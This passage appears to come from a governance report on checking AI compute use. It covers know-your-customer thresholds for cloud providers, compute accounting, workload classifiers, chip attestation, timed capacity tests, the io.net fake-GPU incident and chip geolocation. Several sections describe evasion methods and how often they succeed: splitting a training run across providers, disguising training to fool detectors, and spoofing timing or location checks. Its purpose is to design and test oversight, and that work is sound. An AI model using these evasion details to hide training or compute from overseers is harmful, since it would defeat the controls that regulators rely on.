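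The researchers varied where the company was registered, so some banks heard from a company in a low-risk country and others from one in a country associated with corruption, terrorism or tax avoidance. Some emails mentioned the rules or possible penalties, and others said the owner insisted on secrecy. The researchers also varied the value of the company's stated business, from $250,000 to $25 million over five years, to see whether banks would treat a richer customer differently.

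About 1,000 of the first 5,000 emails received a proper reply. Of the banks willing to open an account, 173 asked for photo identification of the beneficial owner and 328 did not. Many banks focused on the company's director or the person who would sign for the account, which is a weak check because an owner who wants to stay hidden can pay someone else to be the director. The 328 can't be compared directly with the shell-company firms that asked for nothing, because a bank that asked only for the director's passport also counted as non-compliant.

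A 2011 survey by Britain's financial regulator similarly found that a third of banks did not establish who really owned a corporate account even when the risk of money laundering was very high.

The full experiment covered a dozen companies, 5,000 banks and more than 15,000 emails. In the summary published with their data, Findley and colleagues report that banks responded a little to risk and not at all to the size of the customer's business. According to the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists article *Researchers took shell companies on a global shopping trip with financial institutions* (2021), signs of terrorist financing led to more refusals and more unanswered emails. Companies from the British Virgin Islands and the Seychelles got about as many replies as others, but banks were less likely to check them properly.

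These results don't fit well with the simple incentive model of the previous section. Findley, Nielson and Sharman (2024) argue in *Banking bad?* that a bank weighing risk and reward should have responded to both. They think the results may fit better with staff habitually following a standard procedure, whoever the customer is. Nielson (2021) says that smaller and less regulated intermediaries seemed more sensitive to risk than banks.

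The incentive model may still explain how a bank chose its procedure. A bank could apply one cheap routine to every customer because it expects few fines. The experiment varied the customers but not the banks' expected fines, so it can't rule this out. It also matters that $25 million of business over five years is not much for a large bank.

If large cloud companies work like these banks, the standard sign-up form will matter more than telling staff to look out for suspicious customers. If the form asks for the director's passport, staff will usually collect that, even when the problem is the parent company.

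### From shell companies to computing

Cloud and API providers resemble these sellers in ways that make weak checks likely: their customers are remote, a refused customer can often try another seller, and most of the harm falls on other people.

The products differ in what the seller can do after the sale. A firm that sets up a shell company may hear little about it afterward, much like a chip maker after delivery. A cloud account is more like a bank account, because the bank sees continuing activity and can close the account. A cloud provider that accepts a false project description in January may notice in February that the customer is renting a thousand chips, so a poor first check does less damage if someone reviews the later records.

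The benefit of cutting off a customer depends on what the customer wanted. Stopping a three-month training run after three weeks prevents most of the work. Closing an API account doesn't take back the answers the customer has already received, which may be all that someone copying a model needs.

Researchers have also placed undercover orders with DNA synthesis companies, asking for disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus. A DNA company can examine the sequence as well as the buyer, so these orders test whether it recognises a dangerous product. A model developer that sells directly can similarly read the requests it receives. A cloud company usually can't inspect its customers' work this way, so it depends more on knowing the customer.

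The percentages from banks and firms that set up shell companies are therefore poor estimates of how often cloud companies skip checks. The experiments are more useful as a guide to testing cloud and API sellers directly. Such a test needs an ordinary customer for comparison, because a seller that ignores everyone would otherwise appear to be screening customers carefully. It also has to continue past the first reply, because a provider may let a customer open an account with an email address and ask for company papers only when the customer orders a large cluster.

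The small number of sellers is a harder problem. Perhaps ten cloud companies can take the largest jobs, so the difference between 20% and 40% would be two companies. Writing to the same ten repeatedly would give more data but might reveal the test; the shell-company researchers left at least three months between approaches to the same firm. This method suits API resellers better because there can be many more of them.

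## Engineering studies of what a cloud provider can learn from its own records

A cloud provider can learn more from its billing and maintenance records than from a customer's application form. Since 2023, researchers have been studying how well providers can use those records to check customers' claims about the size and purpose of their work.

### Checks that begin with a large order

Egan and Heim proposed in 2023 that the US government require identity checks only for customers who use enough compute to train a leading model. They suggested setting the threshold at the amount of compute used to train models such as OpenAI's GPT-4, which by one estimate cost $50 million to train. Only a handful of models would have exceeded the threshold at the time. The requirement would apply mainly to cloud companies, though it could also cover firms that use their own chips in-house.

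The threshold is a total number of operations because providers can calculate this from the chip-hours they already bill. Egan and Heim wanted the government to revise it regularly. Better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with less computation, which is a reason to lower the threshold. If society becomes better at coping with AI, the government might be able to raise it.

A provider usually hears about a very large order in advance, because chips are scarce enough that a customer who wants thousands of them has to negotiate with sales staff. For customers whose usage grows gradually, Egan and Heim suggest warnings at levels such as 50% and 80% of the threshold. A customer who reached the threshold without having passed the check would lose access. Egan and Heim expect few borderline cases, since most customers use far less than the threshold and the rest use far more.

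Even so, the warnings come late in a project. If a customer trains at a steady rate for 100 days and reaches the threshold on the last day, the first warning comes on day 50. A six-week inquiry into the customer's owners would then end on day 92, when the model is nearly finished. The provider therefore has to act on the size of the order wherever it can and rely on the warnings only for customers whose plans change.

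A customer's total compute use also covers more than the training of one model. Egan and Heim note that, because developers experiment and repeat work, their total use may be two to four times what the final training run takes. A customer who has used 10²⁶ FLOP may therefore have trained a model with only 2.5 to 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The difference is important if the law attaches duties to a particular model, though it hardly affects whose identity to check.

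Under the proposal, providers would collect the usual company documents, the names of directors and beneficial owners, a general description of the project and, where relevant, details of anyone the customer sublets to. They would report customers who match a "high-risk" profile set by the government. Some of the suggested signs of high risk come from documents, such as a name on a sanctions list or an unclear source of funds. Others come from the provider's own records, including heavy data traffic with a country of concern or a request for far more compute than leading models typically need.

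The history of banking suggests that a reporting duty achieves little until someone enforces it. US regulators did not enforce the Bank Secrecy Act's reporting rules between 1972 and 1985, and few banks complied. Reports rose sharply after a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston in 1985, but so did evasion by customers, some of whom split up their payments to stay below the reporting threshold of $10,000 a day.

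### Counting operations

Heim and colleagues call the estimation of a customer's total "compute accounting". The basic formula is

FLOP = peak speed × utilisation × seconds × number of chips

Peak speed is the most operations a chip can perform in a second, and utilisation is the share of that speed the job reaches. A chip with a peak of 10¹⁵ operations a second, running at 40% utilisation for 100 days (8.64 million seconds), performs about 3.5 × 10²¹ operations. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP over the same period therefore needs about 29,000 such chips.

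Heim and colleagues give a larger figure for a similar run, about 60,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for 90 days at 34% utilisation. An H100 peaks at close to 10¹⁵ operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic, and at that speed the formula gives about 38,000 chips. The run would need 60,000 only if each chip's peak were about 6.3 × 10¹⁴. A regulator would have to specify which peak speeds to use, or two providers could report quite different totals for identical jobs.

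The provider knows the number of chips and the hours exactly, but may have to guess at utilisation. In the example, the customer rents about 70 million chip-hours, and the bill alone shows only that it performed no more than 2.5 × 10²⁶ operations, the total at full speed. The provider's estimate is 10²⁶ if it assumes 40% utilisation and 7.5 × 10²⁵ if it assumes 30%, so the assumption can determine whether the customer appears to cross a threshold. Peak speed also depends on the job, because many AI chips perform 8-bit operations about twice as fast as 16-bit ones and the customer chooses which to use.

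Measurements can narrow the range. Heim and colleagues list counters inside the chip that record the number of instructions executed, the rate of memory reads and writes, and the traffic between chips. Power consumption is a rougher guide because it does not rise in proportion to the work. Providers often collect such data already. Even a perfect count would give only an upper limit for any single job, because some of the operations may have belonged to another job.

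### Telling training from other work

Workload classification tries to establish how the chips were used, which the total doesn't show. The same 29,000 chips could be used to train one large model, train fifty small ones or answer questions from the public. The simplest version uses only the customer's order. A customer who asks for tens of thousands of chips joined by a very fast network probably intends to train a large model.

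To judge more precisely, the provider needs to know how training differs physically from inference. In each training step, the chips run the model on some data, calculate how each parameter should change, and update the parameters. The second part takes about twice as much computation as the first, and inference requires only the first. A large training run also has to combine results from all the chips at every step, so the chips alternate between calculating and communicating. Heim and colleagues expect such a run to keep its chips busy at a fairly constant rate, produce regular traffic patterns between machines, and exchange little data with the internet.

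In 2024 it was still unclear how reliably a provider could use these signs, and *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) lists classifying jobs from the data providers already collect as an open question. Some of the best evidence then available came from more than 3,000 jobs recorded on a computing cluster at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, on which classifiers reached 95% accuracy across ten types of AI model. Heim and colleagues cautioned that researchers had mostly produced such data by running the jobs themselves, on few kinds of hardware and with more uniform software than real customers use. The patterns also change as algorithms and chips change, so a provider would have to keep updating its classifier.

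Three studies from 2026 give better evidence. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) recorded nine readings that Nvidia's chips provide by default, including power, temperature and memory use, once a second. They ran 162 different jobs about 1,400 times in all, on nine models of chip, and trained a classifier to separate training from other work. It was right 98.2% of the time, missing about 1% of training and wrongly flagging about 3% of other work.

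Those rates are for 30-second stretches of record, and a 100-day job contains 288,000 of them. The errors probably aren't random, because an unusual scientific simulation that resembles training for 30 seconds is likely to resemble it all day. Averaging over an hour would nearly eliminate random errors, but it probably wouldn't eliminate these. The variety of honest jobs in the test therefore matters more than the length of the recordings. Rahman and Tajdari tested 40 kinds of inference and fewer than 20 kinds of work unrelated to AI, far fewer than a large cloud company's customers run.

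### Disguised jobs

A customer who wants to hide training can slow it down, mix it with other work or vary its rhythm. Rahman and Tajdari tried 20 families of disguise over five rounds, retraining the classifier after each. A classifier trained only on undisguised jobs did badly, catching anywhere from none to all of the disguised runs depending on the method. After being trained on other disguises, it averaged about 95% accuracy on a new one. Its detection rate fell to between 43% and 87% against an evader who had studied its previous version.

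A provider should therefore train its classifier on disguised jobs as well as undisguised ones, and keep the details secret. Training across several chips was harder to hide than training on one, and at least 99.6% of it was detected. This is encouraging because large models need many chips, but the largest machine tested had only eight.

The results also depend on the provider controlling the software that reads the chips. It normally does when it rents out virtual machines. In a "bare metal" rental, the customer installs all the software, including the operating system, and might be able to falsify the readings. The provider could measure the electricity instead. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a probe around the power cables of an Nvidia H200 chip and recorded the current ten million times a second. They could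 distinguish training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy from five seconds of recording, even for AI models that were not in the classifier's training data.

Gargiulo and Kulp also tested four disguises, each time with a classifier trained on the other three. It caught at least 99% of training under three of the disguises and between 48% and 88% under the fourth. They raised the last figure to at least 98% by adding a rule to detect a brief dip in power that the fourth disguise did not remove. Because they designed the rule for that disguise, the improved result is weaker evidence about how well the method would detect untried disguises. All four disguises slowed training, by between 28% and 69%.

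*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) proposes a single meter on the power supply to the whole building, which would avoid the large undertaking of putting a probe on each of 29,000 chips. A large training run makes the power rise and fall about once a second, and the method tracks that rhythm as it drifts. In simulations, it detected at least 96% of undisguised training, with false alarms in 1% of cases. The most effective disguise escaped detection in up to 73% of five-minute observations, but over a whole day the method detected at least 87% of the disguised runs.

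In small-scale trials, that disguise also increased the compute needed to train a model to the same standard by 93% to 267%. If the same increase applied to the example run, the customer would have to rent between about 56,000 and 106,000 chips instead of 29,000, and an order of that size would attract attention by itself.

The simulation is an easier test of the method than a commercial cloud would be. Kimpson and colleagues gave the hidden run 90% of the peak power available for AI work, but one customer's run in a building with hundreds of tenants would contribute much less to the signal. Other equipment with a regular cycle could also cause false alarms.

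In all three studies, researchers ran or simulated the jobs themselves. None used a cloud company's production records, so no one has yet measured how often a provider would wrongly accuse its real customers. A provider could reasonably use a classifier to decide which customers to question, but it would need other evidence before cutting one off.

### One run at four providers

Each provider's records of a split run depend partly on whether the parts run at the same time. The table shows the 10²⁶ FLOP run at one provider, at four providers simultaneously, and at four providers one after another.

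| Arrangement | Chips at each provider | Days at each | FLOP at each | FLOP per second at each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One provider | 29,000 | 100 | 10²⁶ | 1.2 × 10¹⁹ |
| Four at the same time | 7,200 | 100 | 2.5 × 10²⁵ | 2.9 × 10¹⁸ |
| Four in turn | 29,000 | 25 | 2.5 × 10²⁵ | 1.2 × 10¹⁹ |

Either way, each of the four providers counts 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If the threshold is 10²⁶ FLOP, none of them reaches even the 50% warning level.

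Splitting a run across four providers is easier to detect when the customer uses them one after another than when it uses them all at once. Heim and colleagues recommend recording the rate of computation as well as the total. If the customer uses the providers in turn, each one sees a rate that would reach 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days, and it can start asking questions in the first week. If the four parts run at the same time, each provider sees only a quarter of that rate as well as a quarter of the total, though each part would still far exceed a capacity threshold such as the 12 million aggregate TPP in the US rule.

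The parts must exchange results to produce one model. Providers meter the data entering and leaving their buildings, and Heim and colleagues suggest using those records to check whether outside machines took part in a job. A provider that saw training on 7,200 chips with regular bursts of traffic to another cloud would have good reason to ask what was at the other end.

Lowering the threshold would also help. At 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, each of the four parts would exceed it, and the customer would need at least six providers to stay under it. However, more customers would have to go through the full check.

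### Auditing the total for each customer

Avellar and Grunewald (2026) propose "compute provisioning audits" in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*. Under the rule they envision, a foreign cloud company could buy American chips only if it limited how much compute it supplied to certain customers. The audit would check whether the company had kept to the limit.

The provider would gather its records of which machines it assigned to whom, its bills and, where available, readings of utilisation or power. It would then apply the accounting formula to every job, add up the results for each customer and compare each total with the chip-hours billed. Twice a year it would send the totals and supporting records to the Bureau of Industry and Security or to an accredited auditor. To limit the burden, the audits could cover only customers in high-risk countries whose quarterly chip-hours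 exceed a threshold, which Avellar and Grunewald do not specify.

They rate the method's effectiveness as medium, meaning it gives useful assurance but a sophisticated customer could get around it. The rating is their own judgement, since nobody has tried the method in export control. The system for accrediting auditors does not exist yet.

Because the provider does all the calculations itself, the auditor needs something to compare them with, such as the provider's total capacity. A company with 50,000 chips has 219 million chip-hours to sell in half a year. If its reported customers account for 150 million, the remaining 69 million would be enough for the example run. The auditor should therefore require the provider to account for idle machines and its own use as well as its customers.

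Reports twice a year are too infrequent to stop a run in progress. A customer could start a 100-day run just after one report and finish more than two months before the next. If the run spanned a reporting date, each report might show only 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so the auditor would have to keep a running total for each customer. The audits are better suited to penalising a provider afterwards, and the threat of a penalty may still deter it. The warnings that Egan and Heim proposed could lead to action during the run.

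Avellar and Grunewald recognise that customers could split their work among clouds, and say the audits would probably need an information-sharing platform like those banks use against fraud. Providers would have to start comparing customers while their usage was still well below the threshold. If they shared only the names of customers who had used at least half the permitted amount, none of the four providers in the example would report this customer. Sharing names from a tenth of that amount upward would let them catch a run split evenly among up to ten providers, which is about how many could supply jobs of this size.

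A lower starting point would make the platform cover more innocent customers. Some would have large combined totals for ordinary reasons. A company that runs its app on four clouds, so that a failure at one doesn't interrupt the service, could easily have the same total as a developer hiding a training run. Each provider would still have to classify the work before anyone could draw a conclusion from the total.

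### Resellers, subsidiaries and private chips

Resellers make the totals harder to interpret. If a reseller rents 40,000 chips from a cloud company, the cloud company's bill is the same whether the reseller has a thousand small tenants or one tenant using 29,000 of the chips. If the reseller reports its tenants and the cloud company reports the reseller, adding the two reports counts the same work twice. To avoid this, the platform would have to record which capacity had been resold and assign it only to the final user.

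The cloud company can check a reseller's account of its tenants against the traffic between machines. Heim and colleagues point out that such traffic is a sign that the machines are working on the same job, whatever the job is. If 29,000 chips are constantly exchanging data, they probably don't belong to a thousand unrelated tenants. The check requires no information about who the tenants are, so it works even when the reseller keeps poor records or won't share them.

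A company can also open accounts through four subsidiaries. Each account's total will be correct, but it won't show the company's overall use unless someone links the accounts to the parent. Egan and Heim borrow a definition of "beneficial owner" from US financial rules, which is a person who exercises substantial control over a company or owns at least 25% of it. If five partners own 20% each, none of them meets the ownership threshold, and only the vaguer test of control could identify a beneficial owner.

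Connecting accounts too readily causes the opposite mistake. An investment fund that owns 30% of each of six independent start-ups would look like one very large developer if the platform added their work together. The rule for combining accounts would need to distinguish an investor who receives a share of the profits from a parent company that decides how the chips are used.

An audit of cloud customers is least useful when a developer owns its chips, because there is no cloud sale to record. Executive Order 14110, which the US government issued in 2023 and rescinded in January 2025, addressed this gap by requiring companies to report computing clusters with fast networking and a capacity above 10²⁰ operations a second. The 29,000 chips in the example have a peak capacity of 2.9 × 10¹⁹ operations a second, so their owner could have completed a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days without having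 to report the cluster under that rule.

A developer can also combine private and rented chips. If it does three-fifths of the run on its own machines, the cloud provider counts only 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so it doesn't issue the 50% warning. Avellar and Grunewald discuss inspections and remote location checks that could help authorities track exported chips, but locating a chip doesn't reveal how much it has been used or for what purpose.

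### What providers would have to disclose

The records can be sensitive even without prompts, code or training data. If a rival learns that a developer has gone from 5,000 chips to 29,000, it can guess that a new model is on the way and roughly when it will be ready. Several of the largest cloud companies develop AI models themselves, so a platform that circulated customers' totals among providers would give this information to the customers' competitors.

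Detailed measurements can reveal more. Gargiulo and Kulp cite earlier research that used physical signals from chips to recover a neural network's design, and other work that reconstructed users' text from a model's internal activity. But their own classifier lost little accuracy when they kept only one reading in 256, so a provider could discard most of the detail before storing anything. Taking one reading a second, as Rahman and Tajdari did in their test, should reveal even less.

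Egan and Heim suggest comparing customer lists with private set intersection, a cryptographic method that lets two companies find the names they have in common without showing each other the rest. It protects honest customers well, but, like a shared list of refusals, it works against shell companies only if the providers compare the names of beneficial owners.

Privacy law applies to some of this information because the files include individuals' names, identity documents and login addresses. Heim and colleagues warn that a provider may not be free to watch for breaches of AI rules using data it collected for billing. Sending European customers' data to US authorities would also be a problem, because the European Court of Justice has twice struck down arrangements for transferring personal data to the United States. Heim and colleagues suggest that providers could report to the government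 of the allied country where the customer is based, and that government would pass on an agreed part of the information.

On competition law, Egan and Heim take some encouragement from US authorities' statement that a well-designed scheme for sharing cyber threat information is unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. Compute totals are a harder case because they show how much each customer buys from each rival, which is the information cloud companies would need to divide up the market. It would be safer for providers to send their totals to an independent body that added them up and contacted the providers only when a customer crossed the threshold. That body would need strong security of its own because it would hold a valuable collection of secrets.

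### Providers that own part of their customers

These methods depend on the provider being willing to report what it finds. Writing in early 2024, Heim and colleagues question that willingness where a cloud company has close financial ties to an AI developer, as Microsoft then had with OpenAI and Amazon with Anthropic. The provider and the developer both gain from rapid progress, so they have an unusually strong incentive to collude on false reports.

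At an illustrative price of two dollars per chip-hour, the example run brings the provider about $140 million in revenue. If the provider also owns 20% of the developer, and interrupting the run would reduce the developer's value by $10 billion, reporting a violation could cost the provider $2 billion on its stake. A penalty that would deter a cloud company with no stake in the developer might have little effect on this one.

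An auditor in such a case should rely as far as possible on records that neither company controls. The chip maker knows how many chips it delivered, and the electricity supplier knows how much power the building used. At an assumed 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including cooling, 29,000 chips need about 40 megawatts. An independently controlled meter of the kind Kimpson and colleagues propose could help establish whether the chips were training a model.

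Those records still don't identify the user or the purpose of the work. Heim and colleagues recommend outside scrutiny and a whistleblower scheme for companies with close ties, since employees may know a job's purpose even when outside records don't show it. In the longer term, they suggest requiring providers to stay sufficiently independent of their customers, and making a provider's operating licence or supply of advanced chips depend on compliance.

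## Hardware proofs and timed tests of claimed capacity

Billing records are little help when the company making the claim owns the machines. For example, a small data centre may tell a marketplace that it has 100 AI chips to rent out, or a foreign cloud provider may tell an exporter that last year's shipment is still in its racks. A buyer, marketplace or regulator can test the hardware by requesting from each chip a signature that no other chip could produce, or by setting a calculation that weaker machines couldn't finish in time.

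### A signature from the chip

Attestation depends on a private key, a secret number that the maker puts inside the chip. Anyone with the matching public key can check a signature made with the private key, but can't make one. Nvidia's version for its GPUs (graphics processing units, the most common AI accelerators) works roughly as follows, according to *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025) and a guide from the computing marketplace io.net, *Confidential Compute Attestation Overview*.

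1. Nvidia builds a unique private key into each GPU and issues a certificate, a signed statement that the matching public key belongs to a genuine Nvidia device.
2. The verifier collects a chain of five certificates from the GPU and its driver software. It substitutes its own copy of Nvidia's root certificate, on which the others depend, because a tampered driver could supply a false one. It also asks an online service whether Nvidia has revoked any of the certificates.
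3. The verifier sends a fresh random number, so that a dishonest operator can't reuse a reply it recorded last month.
4. The GPU returns a signed report with measurements of its firmware, the low-level software that controls the device. A certificate signed with the built-in key vouches for this signature.
5. The verifier checks the signature and compares the measurements, 128 of them in io.net's guide, with Nvidia's reference values.

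If every step succeeds, the verifier has good evidence that the GPU is a genuine Nvidia product with unmodified firmware and confidential computing switched on. In this mode, the hardware encrypts data so that the operator can't read it. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes a broader check that includes the main processor, which signs a measurement of the software loaded at launch.

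According to io.net's guide, nobody can forge the result, though io.net sells the service and has an interest in saying so. The guide also lists what the check doesn't cover, including the host's operating system, the separation between customers' networks and the physical security of the building. The check doesn't identify the user either, because a GPU produces the same signature for a university as for a front company.

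Attestation also gives only a minimum count. A thousand valid signatures from a thousand different keys show that at least a thousand GPUs exist, but an operator who owns 1,200 can leave 200 of them out.

Many of the consumer and workstation GPUs on rental marketplaces don't support attestation. For these, *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) proposes that the tenant time the GPU's access to different parts of its memory. The pattern of delays depends on the physical layout, so it can distinguish Nvidia's B200, which has two dies in one package, from older designs. This is weaker evidence than a signature and doesn't show that the firmware is intact, but the tenant can collect it without help from a provider that may be dishonest.

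### Calculations with a deadline

A genuine GPU may still deliver less than its specifications suggest, for instance because it is busy with someone else's work. A timed test measures what the GPU can do at that moment. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) proposes sending a GPU a large matrix multiplication and timing the answer. Large matrix multiplications suit this test because AI chips have special circuits for them.

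The verifier can check that a matrix C is the product of A and B without repeating the multiplication, by choosing a random list of numbers r and comparing A(Br) with Cr. For matrices with 10,000 rows and columns, the multiplication takes about 2 × 10¹² operations, over 3,000 times as many as the check, which takes about 6 × 10⁸. A verifier can also set a chain of steps in which each needs the result of the one before, so that many weak chips working together can't pass for one fast chip.

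How the verifier schedules the tests matters as much as the calculation. Suppose a supplier has 20 chips but claims 100, and each puzzle takes one chip ten minutes. If the verifier sends the puzzles one after another, a single chip can solve every puzzle. If it sends 100 different puzzles at once with a deadline of 12 minutes, it gets about 20 answers. Sending only 15 at once would not expose the false claim, since the supplier has enough chips to solve them all in time. The batch has to be larger than the number of chips the supplier really has, which the verifier doesn't know, so it is safest to test all 100 at once.

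Tying each answer to a particular machine would remove the need for this. *LooPIN* (2024), a proposal for a decentralised computing network, gives every device its own key and has verifiers challenge devices at random during the hours their owners have pledged. A late answer is void, because the owner could have used the extra time to fabricate it. But a key ties an answer to a machine only if the owner can't copy the key to another machine, so storing it in ordinary software isn't enough.

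The supplier could also rent the missing chips for the test. At two dollars per chip-hour, renting 80 for an hour costs $160. If the marketplace pays suppliers 20 cents an hour for each chip on standby, the 80 missing chips earn $11,520 in a 30-day month, so renting chips to pass one announced test a month is easily worth the cost. If tests come without warning and the deadline is too short to rent chips, the supplier has to keep 80 rented all month, which costs $115,200 and gives it the capacity it claimed.

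*Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* describes its matrix test as hard to outsource to a remote cloud, but that depends on how tight the deadline is. If the question and answer are short, using a chip of the same model in another city adds only network delay, perhaps a tenth of a second. That delay would easily fit within the deadline for a ten-minute puzzle.

Frequent testing uses capacity that customers could have rented, so a marketplace will want to test no more than necessary. *From Nominal Capacity to Deliverable Compute* (2026) proposes linking the frequency of spot checks to what a supplier could gain by overclaiming. In the example, if a supplier that failed a check lost a $50,000 deposit, a one-in-four chance of a check each month would be enough to make overclaiming for the $11,520 unprofitable on average.

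### Fake GPUs at io.net

In April 2024, io.net discovered that most of the GPUs registered on its network probably did not exist. The company rents out computing power from other people's machines, connected over the internet. It offered suppliers rewards for making GPUs available, and it was about to issue its own cryptocurrency, which many expected it to give to early participants. Suppliers who registered fake GPUs could hope for a larger share.

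On 28 April, io.net's chief executive, Ahmad Shadid, wrote on X, in passages quoted by Chainspot, that people had been selling "virtualized GPUs" and other services for faking devices. About 1.8 million fake GPUs had tried to connect in a single spike ten days earlier. According to Protos' *Solana project CEO says ‘sybil attackers’ gamed metric hoping for airdrop*, attackers also used leaked user IDs to make fake machines appear on the company's public list.

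Protos gives three successive counts for io.net's network. The network had recently reported over half a million machines. io.net's tests then verified 120,000, but people had gamed this number too. Shadid's final figure was about 12,000 GPUs that were real, active and suitable for clustering. Some of the other 108,000 may have been real but idle or unsuitable. Even so, only one in ten "verified" machines made the final count, so the tests must have had a very high rate of false acceptance.

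These figures all come from io.net, which had good reason to want the matter closed. The closest thing to an outside check came from Martin Shkreli, a former drug-company executive who had been criticizing io.net online. He counted 11,107 GPUs by hand on the public list and found 7,648 available when he tried to rent some. The Block's *Solana-based DePIN io.net CEO claims network was attacked in detailed postmortem* reports that an io.net executive hinted that Shkreli had ulterior motives. However, Shkreli's hand count was close to the figure io.net settled on.

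The company's staff were already trying to catch fakes by sending heavy jobs to suspicious machines and banning those that couldn't finish, according to notes of a question session held before the attack, in IO Content Hub's *Token and Reward Related News*. This works on a machine with no processor behind it, but only if somebody suspects it first. Virtualised GPUs are harder to catch because several supposed devices may share one real card, and each could finish its job if they were tested at different times.

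After the attack, io.net's dashboard showed the number of connected devices separately from the number that had passed its test, according to Cryptonews' *Io.net CEO Details Recent Sybil Attack and New Security Measures*. io.net's *Proof-of-Work* describes the current test, which runs every hour and normally takes up to 15 minutes. The device has to find a number that fits a given pattern, much as in Bitcoin mining. The system also checks the device's memory, because GPUs that solve such puzzles equally fast may have different amounts of it. If io.net staggered the tests across the hour, one GPU could still take them on behalf of about four claimed GPUs.

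Under the rules in *Monitor Block Rewards*, a device that a customer has hired that hour is exempt from the new test's puzzle and has to show only that it stayed online. A real customer would notice a GPU that did nothing, so the exemption is sensible in that case. But a supplier might be able to avoid the test by hiring its own machine, if the reward was worth more than the fee.

Timed tests can also reject honest suppliers. According to *Proof-of-Work*, a correctly configured device has a slight chance of running out of time. A device takes 720 tests in a 30-day month, so even a failure rate of one in 1,000 would give an honest supplier about a 51% chance of failing at least once. A marketplace that tests this often should let suppliers retake a failed test before it penalises them.

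In November 2024, io.net announced another check using zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone prove a statement without revealing the information behind it. Invezz's *io.net partners with NovaNet to launch zero knowledge proofs* (2024) repeats the companies' claim that the method can detect attempts to reroute a test to other hardware, but gives no independent results. io.net now offers attestation, which is stronger evidence, for machines with Nvidia H200s that support confidential computing.

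### Where the chips are

Export officials want to know whether a genuine chip is still in the country the exporter sold it to. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes how to estimate the chip's location from the time it takes to reply. Servers at known places, called landmarks, each send the chip a challenge and time its signed reply. The verifier converts each delay into a distance and looks for the location that best fits all the distances.

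Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply that arrives ten milliseconds after the request must come from within 1,000 kilometres. An operator can delay a reply but can't make it travel faster than light. A quick reply to a landmark server in Singapore is therefore strong evidence that the chip is near Singapore, but a slow one may only mean that the network was busy.

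Without the signature, the operator could put an ordinary computer next to the landmark to answer in the chip's place. Even with it, an operator may be able to use a fast private line to make a chip appear closer than it is. Internet traffic usually takes indirect routes, so a verifier might assume 60 kilometres of distance per millisecond of delay instead of the physical limit of 100. A chip 1,000 kilometres away on a nearly straight line could then appear to be only 600 kilometres away. Avellar and Grunewald suggest placing many landmarks near high-risk countries and registering each chip at a specific address. They also warn that anyone who gains control of a landmark can falsify its timings.

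*Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* reports one encouraging trial, which used 169 measuring points on the internet to locate a rented B200 machine. The trial placed the machine within 44 kilometres of the data centre the provider had named and ruled out all 11 decoy locations. That is precise enough to distinguish Malaysia from mainland China, but not one building from another. The trial tested only one machine, whose operator was apparently not trying to deceive anyone.

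Avellar and Grunewald cite an estimate of less than $1 million to develop the firmware for such a system and between $2.5 million and $12.5 million a year to run the landmarks. A rudimentary prototype already exists for the H100. The method works only on chips that are switched on and connected, so it can't detect the theft of a chip from a warehouse until that chip is next online.

Nvidia is developing a version that times replies to its own servers, reportedly starting with its Blackwell chips, so Nvidia would receive the measurements before any government agency. The title of Nvidia's announcement describes the software, a fleet-management service now known as Fleet Intelligence, as "opt-in". An operator that had diverted some of its chips could decline to join, or enrol only the chips that were still in the right place, so the service is useful mainly to honest operators who want to prove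 where their chips are.

Inspectors can also check machines in person. Avellar and Grunewald propose that inspectors compare the serial numbers on a random sample of machines with a list supplied in advance. If a tenth of the machines in a large hall are dummies, a sample of 30 has about a 96% chance of including at least one. The list is a weak point, because US export records show what a company has received over the years, not what it should still have on site.

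The inspectors must also be able to tell working servers from fakes. In 2026, US prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. The indictment alleges that they replaced missing servers with non-working replicas carrying the maker's labels and serial-number stickers. During an inspection, one of the men allegedly posed as an assistant from the site's law firm. Avellar and Grunewald recommend checking that the equipment works, and suggest that inspectors could confirm a serial number by switching on the chip and requesting its signature.

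A cheaper alternative would be for the regulator to choose serial numbers at random and give the owner 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to a nearby US embassy or consulate. A chip that arrives on time was probably in the country when the regulator requested it. This would hardly disrupt a data centre that already replaces faulty hardware. In one group of 1,056 GPUs, staff replaced about 0.45% a year.

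### A record of all traffic

A location check doesn't show what a cluster of chips is doing. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes recording everything that enters or leaves a data centre, so that an operator can't secretly take away the results of undeclared work. The design is for international agreements, under which a country might let a rival check its data centres but would not let the rival read the traffic.

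A device on every connection between the cluster and the outside world would convert the data into hashes, which are short codes that change completely if the data changes. The verifier would receive only the hashes, and the operator would keep the data. Later, the verifier could pick any hash and require the operator to send the original questions and answers to a secure facility, which would run the model again and check whether the output gave the same hash. If the operator had misreported one record in 1,000, checking 3,200 at random would give a 96% chance of finding at least one false record.

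Neither side would have to trust a processor the other had supplied. Passive splitters in the optical fibre would give each side a copy of the signals, so the operator could confirm that only hashes were leaving and the verifier could confirm that nobody had altered them. This addresses a weakness of attestation between hostile states, which is that a highly capable adversary might tamper with a chip's design or fabrication. Cankaya and colleagues cite a survey of ways to verify chip manufacturing, which found that no single technique gives enough assurance against such an adversary.

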